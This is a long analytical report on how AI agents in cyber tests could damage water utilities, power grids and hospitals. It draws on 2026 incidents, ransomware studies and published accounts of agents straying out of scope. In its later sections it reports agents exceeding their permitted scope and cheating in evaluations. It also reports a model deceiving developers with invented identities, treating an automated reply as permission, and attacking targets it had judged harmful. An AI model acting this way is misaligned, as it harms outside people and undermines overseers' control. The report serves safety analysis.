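Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) states that no Minnesota city had asked residents to change how they used drinking water, which appears to contradict Braham's request. But the state's IT agency had said on 28 July only that it knew of no *active* requests, and Braham's may have ended by then.

Other states soon reported attacks. Michigan had nine affected water systems by 1 August. *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (Scripps News, 2026) quotes an official who said all nine were operating safely. The Next Web puts the total at 12 states.

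The trouble was more serious at some utilities, which reported flooding and lost pressure, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a warning from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates American drinking water. CISA said that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. It later judged that none of the July attacks caused significant disruption, so it must have been using "significant" to mean something worse than a boil-water notice.

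The attackers mostly used the same simple method, locking staff out of PLCs by changing passwords and network addresses. The effects on a town could range from a blank screen to a loss of water pressure. The FBI and EPA found that the damage depended on the PLC's model and function, whether it controlled equipment or only monitored it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation.

AI's role in these attacks is uncertain. The NSA's warning about AI-generated scripts concerned a type of controller that Sabin connects with the attacks on water systems. But the scripts were for Siemens controllers, and as of late July the FBI had seen the water attacks only on Rockwell Automation controllers. Help Net Security says that nobody has publicly attributed any of the incidents to AI. Even if AI wrote a script used in the attacks, the person running it would still have chosen the targets.

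It is also uncertain who the attackers were. Mondaq reports that two groups linked to Iran claimed responsibility for the Minnesota attack. Robert M. Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, told SecurityWeek that Iran was probably behind the attacks but that another country could have staged them to look Iranian. The attackers' identity matters a great deal to governments, but it makes little difference to what the equipment allowed them to do.

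### Running a network by hand

Waterworks are well suited to manual operation as a backup. A person can often start a pump from its own panel, read a gauge on the tank and come back a few hours later. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to practise manual operation regularly. On 28 July 2026, CISA and partner agencies published advice on isolating vital operational technology from other networks during an attack while keeping the service running.

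A grid is harder to run by hand. Crews can restore power by opening and closing breakers at substations, as they did in Ukraine, but nobody can manually adjust hundreds of generators in the few seconds available to stop a fall in frequency. Automatic controls at the power stations and batteries have to do that, and they can usually keep working without the central control room.

Electricity supplies are better staffed than water supplies. Large power companies have control rooms staffed day and night, and crews who regularly repair storm damage. About 45,000 American water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and many lack the money, staff and expertise for good cybersecurity, according to CyberScoop's *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026). Remote connections have also let utilities cut staff, and Hammer describes plants where two people now do work that used to take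 six. Two people can check a pump every few hours for a day or two, but they would struggle to do it for a month while also running the rest of the plant.

An attack on many towns at once makes this worse, because small utilities often share contractors. A contractor who looks after 20 towns cannot be in all of them on the same night. The FBI and EPA noticed that third parties had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so attackers who succeeded at one site could repeat the attack at others. A shared contractor can therefore leave many towns open to the same attack and then be the person they all call for help.

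Repair time can depend more on spare parts than on staff or skill. A utility may not need to replace a locked PLC if it has a clean copy of the program and can reset the password. If the PLC is broken, a common model may arrive within days, but manufacturers no longer make some older ones. A large pump can take weeks or months to replace. The worst case is a large power transformer, which manufacturers build to order. Delivery often takes two years or more, and moving one can require special vehicles. An intruder who destroys a transformer therefore causes a far longer outage than one who only opens breakers. Protective relays are installed partly to prevent such damage.

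### From nuisance to mass harm

The table ranks outcomes by how many barriers remain once an intruder can send commands to equipment (the fifth rung of the ladder of access). The counts are rough inferences from how typical systems work, and a particular site may have more or fewer barriers.

| Outcome | Barriers that must fail | Closest published case |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lose a screen or remote control; service continues | None | Plymouth, 2026 |
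| A tank overflows | One: a separate float switch or similar cut-off | Muleshoe, 2024 |
| A town loses pressure and has to boil water | Two: stored water and manual fallback | Several US utilities, 2026 |
| A region loses power for hours | Three: separate controls at each substation, operators who can block commands, and alternative lines | Ukraine, 2015 |
| A country loses power for a day or more | Four: separate controls at many large sites, reserves, load shedding, and a quick restart | None from a cyberattack |
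| Customers drink a harmful overdose | Five: controller limits, pump size, dilution, analyser, and staff checks | None from a cyberattack; Hooper Bay, 1992, from faulty equipment |

Outcomes near the top are easier to cause, which fits the record of 2026, when many utilities lost control of equipment and far fewer lost water pressure. The order does not reflect how much harm each outcome could do. A national blackout could endanger far more people than a chemical overdose in a village's water supply, because hospitals, water pumps and heating all need electricity.

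Counting barriers can also overstate safety, because one command may remove several. Suppose each of the five barriers against an overdose has a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. But the limits on the dose and the analyser's alarm may both be in the PLC's program. An intruder who can rewrite that program has only three barriers left, and the chance that all of them fail is 1 in 1,000. The FBI and CISA advisory describes changes of this kind to alarms and safe limits.

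The first three rows are the most plausible outcomes for an agent that strayed out of a test, since a single exposed controller could be enough. The two blackouts would normally require commands to many sites within a short time. Testers cannot entirely rule this out, because about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and one installer's password may give access to the controllers of several towns. But an agent looking for a flag would have little reason to stop 50 generators at once.

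## What could happen to hospital patients?

An attacker can harm hospital patients by cutting staff off from the ordinary computers that hold patient records, laboratory results, scans and prescriptions, without sending a command to any medical machine. Staff then have to treat people more slowly and with less information. A patient with a stroke or a heart attack may not be able to wait an hour.

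Nearly all the evidence comes from attacks with ransomware, software that criminals use to lock an organisation's files until it pays. No published account describes an agent under test inside a hospital's clinical systems, and the Medicare and Mayo Clinic cases involved websites. An agent that strayed into a hospital's systems would have little reason to lock everything, so the ransomware figures probably overstate the damage it would do directly. However, staff who found an intruder might shut systems down themselves, as the pipeline companies did.

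### A late blood result

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with chest pain, and the doctor orders a test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. On a normal day, the result reaches the bedside like this:

1. The doctor's computer sends the order to the laboratory's server, and a printer produces a barcode label for the tube.
2. In the laboratory, an analyser scans the barcode and gets the order from the server.
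3. The analyser measures the troponin and sends the number back.
4. The server adds the number to the man's record and alerts the doctor if it is too high.
5. The doctor starts treatment or sends him to have a blocked artery opened.

If a hospital's laboratory server fails, the analyser may still work, but it can't receive test orders or send results. Staff have to write the patient's name on the tube, enter the test by hand, copy the result onto paper and phone the ward. Each step takes time, and a mistake at any of them can attach the result to the wrong patient.

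The delay also grows as the outage goes on. For example, if 50 samples arrive every hour and staff can report only 30 by hand, the backlog grows by 20 an hour and reaches 120 after six hours. At 30 an hour, a new sample then waits four hours. The laboratory can test samples from patients with suspected heart attacks first, but this makes everybody else wait longer. Hospitals therefore also send ambulances elsewhere and cancel planned operations to reduce the number of samples.

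In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies of attacks in 13 countries and searched health forums on Reddit. They listed 316 harms, including a four-hour wait for a troponin test, and 184 of the harms came from Reddit posts. Nobody can verify most of the posts, and the total doesn't measure how often harm occurs. The list is more useful as a record of the ways an attack can hurt patients.

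### What paper can't replace

When a hospital's computers fail, staff switch to paper records. They can write down new care, but a blank form doesn't contain the patient's history. In the studies that Straw and colleagues reviewed, if staff missed an allergy at admission, ward staff were unlikely to discover it later. Surgeons could not look at earlier scans, and cancer specialists had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory.

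Some hospitals also lost access to their emergency protocols, which they kept on an internal website that had gone down. In others, the phones and pagers failed, so staff had trouble calling a colleague to a dying patient. Intensive care is especially vulnerable because computers there often calculate doses and track trends that a nurse would otherwise have to work out by hand.

Slower harms are easier to overlook. The share of hip fracture patients who developed pressure ulcers in hospital rose from 2.1% before one attack to 3.1% after it. A change that small could have other causes, but it's plausible that nurses who spend their shift copying charts have less time to turn patients in bed.

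### WannaCry and Synnovis

On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread worldwide and infected 34 hospital trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS), though the attack was not aimed specifically at the NHS. Another 46 trusts were not infected but reported disruption because they took precautions or shared systems with an infected trust. A researcher stopped the spread that evening.

*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared infected and uninfected trusts in the week after the attack. Infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients and cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments. Across the NHS, at least 139 cancelled appointments were for patients with suspected cancer.

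The researchers found no difference in deaths in emergency departments, but they called deaths there a crude measure of harm. The measure leaves out anybody who died on a ward or at home. The margin of error also allows for about 0.1 extra deaths per trust per day, or up to 24 deaths over seven days at 34 trusts.

*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, which studied a different question, found that trusts affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about 7 points higher for 2017. If the average on this index is 100, as is common, one week of disruption could have caused the whole difference only if deaths that week were almost five times the normal number. A more likely explanation is that hospitals with outdated computers also had other problems.

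In June 2024, ransomware disabled most of the computer systems at Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals in south-east London. The hospitals' own computers still worked, but doctors could get only a fraction of the usual blood tests. The two hospital trusts most affected postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. Hospitals could not match blood quickly, so they relied on type O, which is safe for most patients, and national supplies of it ran short.

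Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death. King's College Hospital, where the patient died, announced in 2025 that a long wait for a blood result was one of several factors that contributed to the death. This took a year to become public, so early statements that an attack has hurt nobody deserve some caution.

Other deaths are harder to attribute. In 2020 a woman in Germany died after a cyberattack forced her ambulance to go to a more distant hospital, but prosecutors could not establish that the delay had killed her. In the United States, a hospital settled a lawsuit over a baby's death after a cyberattack, but the settlement does not prove what caused the death.

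### The hospitals next door

Patients who can't go to an attacked hospital have to go elsewhere. In May 2021 ransomware hit four hospitals in San Diego and disrupted them for four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined 19,857 visits to two nearby emergency departments that belonged to a different organisation.

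| Measure at the two nearby departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks during | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment area | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

The study had no comparison group, and the researchers warned that the season or infectious disease could explain some of the changes. Total visits stayed high after the attack, so the attack may not have caused all of that increase. The rise in ambulance arrivals is better evidence of the attack's effect because arrivals fell again once the attacked hospitals recovered.

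The number of strokes more than doubled, but the median time from arrival to a brain scan hardly changed (19 minutes before, 18 during). The two departments seem to have protected their most urgent patients while others waited longer or gave up waiting. But with only 47 strokes, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on treatment.

*Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) found a similar shift of patients across eight attacks on 15 California hospitals (Healthcare Brew, *Study when one hospital is hacked others are hurt too*, 2024). Emergency visits at the attacked hospitals fell by about 8% in the first week and 16% in the second. Visits at nearby hospitals rose by as much as 7% (Physician's Weekly, *Drop in ED visits admissions seen in hospitals targeted by ransomware*, 2024).

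The most alarming figure comes from a study reviewed by Straw and colleagues. Among patients who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital, the share who survived in good neurological condition fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near an attacked one. A few hospitals see only a small number of these cases in a month, and one survivor among 22 patients would give a rate of 4.5%. The drop is large enough to take seriously, but the percentages could have been very different if two or three more people had lived.

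Diverting patients to other hospitals works best in cities. When ransomware hit rural American hospitals, the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times as far away as it was for urban hospitals that were hit.

### Deaths among patients already in hospital

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on deaths. It links ransomware attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021 with insurance claims from Medicare, the US public scheme that mainly covers people over 65. The study concentrates on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, because the attack could not have affected who was admitted before it. A hospital under attack may turn away the sickest new arrivals, which would distort a comparison of new patients.

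Those patients differ from people who went home before the attack, because long stays usually mean serious illness. The researchers therefore measured the gap in death rates between the two groups at attacked hospitals and subtracted the same gap at similar hospitals elsewhere in the state. Before they adjusted for differences between patients, the calculation was:

Extra deaths = 3.95 − 2.77 = 1.18 percentage points

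After the researchers adjusted for age, illness and type of care, the increase in the in-hospital death rate was 1.27 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 3.74%. When they used hospitals attacked later as the comparison, the increase was 1.40 points, compared with an average of 3.64%. That is a relative increase of 34% to 38%, or about one extra death for every 70 to 80 Medicare patients caught in an attack.

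The estimate is uncertain. The first result has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 2.1 points. When Neprash and colleagues left out two very large attacks, the increase was 1.15 points and its confidence interval just included zero, though the result remained statistically significant in the version that used hospitals attacked later. In an earlier draft with a broader comparison group, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found an increase of only 0.77 points, which could have been due to chance (P = 0.07).

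The draft also reported no increase in deaths within 30 days. Some patients who died in hospital might otherwise have died soon after leaving, or the 30-day figures may have been too noisy to show an effect. But the increase in in-hospital deaths was larger in the 31 attacks where the press had reported diverted ambulances or delayed care, as one would expect if the disruption caused the deaths.

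The researchers estimate from these results that ransomware killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients over the six years. SecureWorld (2024) reported an earlier estimate of 42 to 67. Neither figure includes younger patients without Medicare, so the total was probably higher.

The researchers found no significant increase in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals. This suggests that most inpatients are in less danger when their hospital is crowded than when it loses its computers. The finding is consistent with the cardiac arrest figures, which concern new emergencies.

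### Pumps, scanners and air

Researchers have shown in laboratories that an intruder could control some medical devices. In 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration advised hospitals to stop using the Hospira Symbiq infusion pump because somebody on the hospital's network could change the dose. The agency knew of no patient to whom this had happened. In 2021 the security company McAfee showed that it could alter another manufacturer's pump to deliver a wrong dose the next time staff used it.

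There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker injuring a patient by changing a pump's dose. When attacks on real hospitals affected devices, staff mostly lost the use of them or the information they provided. WannaCry locked staff out of MRI scanners, and other attacks disabled radiotherapy machines while cancer patients were partway through treatment. In a Reddit post collected by Straw and colleagues, a staff member described a baby's death after a monitor tracked the mother's heart rate instead of the baby's. The account is unverified, but it shows how dangerous a wrong but plausible reading can be.

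An agent that reached a single infusion pump could hurt one patient, if the pump accepted its commands and no nurse noticed. Many hospitals have a central server that sends dose limits to hundreds of pumps, so one wrong limit could remove a safeguard for many patients. An overdose would then require a second mistake, such as a nurse typing 50 instead of 5. This is an inference from how the pumps work.

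The building automation system controls ventilation. It holds the air pressure in operating theatres slightly above the corridor's to keep germs out, and the pressure in isolation rooms for infectious patients below the corridor's to keep germs in. If a theatre's fans stopped, staff would probably notice and postpone operations. Reversed airflow in an isolation room would be harder to spot, especially if the screen still showed the right pressure.

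Medical oxygen is better protected because it usually flows from a pressurised tank through mechanical valves, with cylinders in reserve. An agent might silence a networked alarm or falsify a tank-level reading, but in most hospitals no command would let it shut off the gas.

### Why the MONAI Label case was not a hospital breach

In November 2026, Amazon reported that AI agents had found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source medical imaging tool. According to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026), a person had given the agents a list of university addresses in East Asia and told them to gain command access. This was a deliberate attack rather than a test that went wrong, and Amazon linked the operator to China with moderate confidence.

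The agents mostly chose their own methods. They spent about 16 hours trying to break into one university's database and more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, but both attempts failed. Then they came across MONAI Label, and about 11 minutes after they started exploring it, they were writing files on the server. In a later session they took full control. The operator stepped in once, to direct them to a second university that ran the same software.

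Researchers use MONAI Label to mark features such as tumours on medical images and to train AI models with the results. The servers belonged to universities, and Amazon did not report any theft of images or patient data, according to Infobae's *Amazon identifica falla en un software médico, tomaron servidor en 11 minutos* (2026). There is no evidence in the published accounts that the agents reached a system used to treat patients. Amazon inferred the break-in at the second university but had not confirmed it.

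The case is still relevant to hospitals because many also do research. A research server may hold copies of real scans, and if it is connected to the hospital's image archive, an intruder could try to reach that too. The developers added a fix to the program's source code in October, but when the attack became public, the latest packaged version still had the flaw.

### Exposed, interrupted or altered

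Reports about hacked hospitals often merge three kinds of harm:

| Harm | Example | How people find out | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of health data | Criminals publish a patient's photographs | A ransom demand, a leak, or never | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Interruption of care | A troponin result arrives four hours late | Screens go blank or results stop | Restore the systems and clear the backlog |
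| Wrong treatment from altered data | A record no longer lists a penicillin allergy | A patient reacts badly, or somebody compares records | Find every change and check every patient it affected |

A data breach can harm patients without interrupting their treatment. Attackers who broke into Lehigh Valley Health Network, an American hospital group, published photographs of breast cancer patients undressed to the waist. An agent that only read such records would expose them even if it published nothing. An attack can also stop a laboratory for weeks without identifying any patient to outsiders.

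Altered data may be the hardest of the three to detect, because the hospital carries on as usual. An operator who doubts a tank level can go and look at the tank, but a doctor can't check a potassium level or blood group by looking at the patient. Unusual results are also common in sick patients, so a false one may not stand out. Laboratories compare new results with a patient's earlier ones, but this helps only if the change is large and the earlier results are correct.

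Spot checks may miss a small number of changes. Suppose a laboratory reports 2,000 results a day, an intruder alters 20, and staff repeat 50 tests chosen at random. The chance that none of the 50 was altered is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%, so on most days staff find nothing. If the intruder alters only two results, the chance is about 95%.

In 2019 Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used AI to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them, then showed the scans to three radiologists. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and missed it in 94% of those with tumours removed. After learning about the manipulation, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed. The experiment did not affect any patient's treatment. It tested only three radiologists, but their errors were too frequent to be explained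 by chance.

Backups help less against altered records than against ransomware. If the changes began a month ago, yesterday's backup contains them too, and a backup from before the changes lacks a month of genuine results. Until staff know which entries to trust, they may have to repeat tests and delay treatment.

There seems to be no confirmed case of an attacker injuring a patient by deliberately altering records, but such a case would be easy to miss. Ghafur and colleagues mention published examples of patients who died because of incorrect data after IT failures, so deliberately altered data could also kill.

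### When the power or water fails outside

An attack on a utility can disrupt a hospital even if the hospital's own computers are untouched. Emergency generators typically start within about ten seconds, and batteries keep the most important equipment running until then. But generators may supply only part of the building, and their fuel lasts one to several days. A local blackout of a few hours is therefore much less dangerous than a national blackout in which roads are jammed and every hospital needs diesel at once.

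Water is harder to replace. Hospitals need it for washing, sterilising instruments and often cooling. The most urgent use is dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. A machine typically uses about 0.5 litres of purified water a minute, or 120 litres over a four-hour session. Treating 20 patients a day therefore takes about 2,400 litres, plus the water lost in purification. Boiling isn't enough, because dialysis water has to be free of chemicals as well as germs. Most patients need treatment three times a week, so a clinic can postpone sessions by a day but not by a week.

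A regional failure also removes the protection that the San Diego patients had, because nearby hospitals lose grid power too. Hospitals may also have more patients to care for, since people who use ventilators or oxygen machines at home often have only a few hours of battery power. When it runs out, they need a hospital with a working generator.

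## Can an agent that means no harm still cause damage?

It can, because some industrial equipment fails when somebody merely looks for it on a network. Criminals and hostile states disrupt hospitals and power companies on purpose. An agent under test has no such purpose, which supports a reassuring argument:

1. The agent is trying to get the flag.
2. Disrupting a pump, a breaker or a ventilator would not help it get the flag.
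3. So the agent will leave physical processes alone.

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from new technology. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026), he says an AI system might have no clear motive to hack a hospital, whereas people seeking a ransom or a geopolitical advantage do. But the conclusion that such a system would not disrupt a hospital depends on an unstated assumption, that an agent disrupts a process only when disruption helps it.

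### What an agent does on the way to the flag

The evidence mostly supports the claim that agents pursue the flag. In September 2026 Anthropic published a longer assessment of its incidents and added a fourth, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. In all four incidents, the models either kept working on the exercise or tried to stop, and Anthropic found no sign of any other goal.

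An agent pursuing a single goal can still break into systems beyond its intended target. The internal research model worked on its intended target until that machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It then scanned neighbouring addresses, mistook the computers there for other competitors' targets, and broke into some of them. A water company with a server at one of those addresses could have been among the victims. Agents with no flag to find can also break into systems, as one did with the Medicare portal while researching drug spending.

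Disruption may sometimes help an agent complete its task. In an industrial exercise, disruption may be the task, as it was in the PLC experiment by Zhou and colleagues. If an agent given that task mistook a real waterworks for the fictional one, it would have reason to interfere with the pump. Even in an ordinary exercise, an agent might restart a server to load new settings, or change a value to see whether it has permission. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 deleted records at the real company it attacked.

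### The robotic arm, the wafers and the gas pipeline

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that equipment is disrupted only on purpose. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a short guide from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes three accidents that happened during security work and network maintenance. Two involved a ping sweep, which sends a brief message to every address on a network to see which devices respond.

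- **Robotic arm:** During a ping sweep of a network that controlled 9-foot robotic arms, one arm swung through 180 degrees. Its controller had been on standby. The person in the room happened to be out of reach.
- **Wafers:** A ping sweep to make an inventory of devices froze a system that controlled chip production. It ruined $50,000 worth of wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips.
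- **Gas pipeline:** A gas utility hired consultants to test its office network. They carelessly strayed into a part that was directly connected to the SCADA system, which locked up. The utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours, and its customers lost service.

The gas pipeline case is the closest to that of an agent straying outside its permitted scope, because the consultants had permission to test one network and wandered into another. They were people with a contract and a client, and they presumably knew something about pipelines.

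The NIST guide to operational technology repeats these accounts, so the two documents describe the same three accidents. Duggan names no companies and gives no dates, which makes the accounts hard to check. He says that the sweep caused the failure at the chip plant, but says only that the arm moved during a sweep. The accounts also can't show how often a scan does damage, because the total number of tests is unknown.

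The accidents are at least 21 years old, and newer controllers are probably more robust. Companies such as Censys scan the whole internet continually, so a controller that froze whenever it was contacted would be unlikely to keep working for a week online. But this is evidence only about how internet-exposed devices respond to fairly gentle scans. A controller behind a firewall may never have received an unexpected message, and an agent that got into the office network could be the first to send it one.

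Old equipment also stays in use for a long time, so some controllers installed when Duggan was writing may still be running. In October 2026 Sabin reported that industrial systems could still be sensitive to unexpected traffic, and that even a failed attack might disrupt essential services. There seems to be no public count of how often scans disrupt working plants today, so it is hard to say how much safer plants have become.

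### How probing breaks things

Duggan gives several reasons why a scan that would not affect an office computer can stop a controller. The processor is typically generations old and easy to overload. The controller's network may be so slow that the scan alone fills it. The controller's software has usually handled only the few kinds of message its normal work requires, so a bug can go unnoticed for years until a scanner sends something unusual.

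Other kinds of damage can happen without a fragile controller. The examples below are inferences from how such systems generally work, and none comes from a published case involving an agent under test.

Many login pages lock an account after several wrong passwords, which keeps out the real owner as well as the agent. At the small waterworks, the operator on call might be unable to check an alarm from home because an agent's guesses kept the account locked, and somebody would have to drive to the well.

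A controller may also accept only a few connections at a time. If an agent opens several and does not close them, the SCADA server may be unable to connect. The pump keeps running, but the operator screen stops updating, so staff can no longer see the current tank level.

The problem grows with the number of agents. Suppose a controller can answer 100 requests a second. One agent sending one request a second would have no noticeable effect. But 700 agents doing the same, about as many as joined the attack on Hugging Face, would send seven times as many requests as the controller could handle. No single agent would be doing anything unusual, so limits on each agent's behaviour would not prevent the overload.

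Agents also leave things behind on systems they access. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that after its July incident, AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there. Anthropic's internal research model put a remote-control script on an outsider's system. Leaving a change behind is worse on a controller, where an altered set point stays in force until somebody notices it. Mythos 5's session at Anthropic timed out while the model was still preparing another malicious package. An agent that stopped a pump to test its access might likewise run out of time before restarting the pump.

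Finally, the owner may stop the service after finding an intruder, as Colonial Pipeline did, because staff cannot know what the intruder wants.

### Do agents stay in scope?

Clear limits on a test would prevent much of this damage if agents always kept to them, but some do not. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI found in July that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in cyber evaluations. AISI defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

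AISI then studied a more serious violation, the supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the target will later install. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of a pre-release version of the OpenAI model with the cyber classifiers off. AISI gave the model a cyber evaluation to complete and did not ask for a supply-chain attack. Language models simulated everything the agent dealt with, so no real system was at risk.

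GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI used stricter wording that limited the scope to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

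Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, but asking is a useful safeguard only if somebody is there to refuse. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The 29.2% does not estimate how often Astra would attack outsiders in a real test. AISI's main caution was that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. It might have been bolder because nothing seemed real, or more careful because it suspected a test of its conduct. AISI's scenarios also drew on lessons from earlier incidents, so they probably offered more temptation than an average evaluation. Neither account mentions a simulated utility.

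OpenAI's own results suggest the opposite. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to lose data or get around controls while browsing or doing office work. The tests were different, so both sets of results could be right. If so, a model that stays in scope in one kind of exercise may leave it in another, and a water company could take little reassurance from a good score in a general test.

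### Negligence or misalignment?

Some experts regard the incidents of 2026 as failures of containment. Gulf News quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, as saying that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in sandboxes with very lax security. He thinks OpenAI's agents communicated with each other because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, also a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the Hugging Face attack an example of negligence. Olivia Buzek, an engineer at IBM, noted that developers often train such systems to complete a task by any available means.

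Good evidence supports this reading. Anthropic's models could get online only because of a set-up mistake, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. In the AISI case, the prompt named the networks in scope, but nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet. OpenAI notes that AISI considers this a possible contributing cause.

Others see signs of misalignment, meaning that a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend because of something in the model itself. Anthropic has moved towards this view. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on those statements. It now blames biased reasoning, in which the models discount evidence that a target is real, and recklessness in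 pursuing the task.

In experiments on Mythos 5's run, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run on its own, and they classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified such signs in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. With stronger evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote this rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead in about 45% of replays, much the same as without that evidence. Only a blunt statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package as planned.

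Mythos 5 behaved similarly in the AISI case. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that it often agreed an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

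Containment alone doesn't easily explain that difference, since all four models faced similar conditions. But replays are limited evidence because they start partway through a run, so the model may just continue what was already under way. Anthropic also used AI models to classify many of the results.

Both readings seem partly right. The open connection explains how the agents could reach strangers, and the models' tendencies help explain why some attacked and others did not. Even if the agents did what they had learned in training, as Misra says, they could still be misaligned, because training can teach a model something its developers did not want. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause.

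A waterworks faces much the same immediate risk whether a scan comes from a badly configured sandbox or a reckless model, because a controller that freezes when scanned will freeze in either case. The agent's motive affects the expected harm only if it changes the agent's chances of reaching and controlling the system, or how severe the consequences would be.

The remedy depends on whether poor containment is the whole problem. If it is, closing the sandbox solves it. If the models are also at fault, developers have to correct them too, because the same tendencies could appear in ordinary work outside any sandbox. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The Medicare breach is a reason to doubt that, because another company's agent caused it while working on a research task.

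### A test agent, a criminal and a state attacker

An agent under test differs from human attackers in ways that make some kinds of damage less likely and others more likely. This table lists typical patterns, which have many exceptions.

| | Agent under test | Criminal | State attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Complete the task or get a good score | Money | Information, or the ability to disrupt a service later |
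| Persistence | Hours or days, until the run ends | Until the victim pays or the attack stops being worthwhile | Months or years |
| Speed | Fast, with no need for rest | Fast when using AI tools | Often slow, to avoid notice |
| Willingness to stop | Depends on the model and its instructions | Stops when there is no profit | Stops on orders |

A single intrusion by a test agent could be more likely to break something than one by a careful spy, though the spy could do far more harm later. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025) describes Chinese state-linked groups as organised around keeping access for long periods without detection. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has good reason not to crash a controller, although the people behind Triton seem to have caused a shutdown by accident. A test agent may have no such reason. AISI's early ranges did not penalise agents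 for setting off alarms, so an agent could probe noisily without lowering its score.

A test agent usually spends less time in a system, but it can still be there longer than a town's stored water lasts. At the small waterworks, the tank lasts eight hours after the pump stops. In Anthropic's four incidents, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a newer AISI range with stronger protections, GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to succeed and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6. That range had automated protection but no staff to respond.

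Willingness to stop is the least predictable difference. When Anthropic replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with a reminder to stay in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. The internal research model had stopped by itself when it recognised a real company, but in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic added an instruction allowing it to end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. At least some of these agents may therefore have carried on partly because they had no permitted way to stop.

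## What limits should hold before an agent is tested near such systems?

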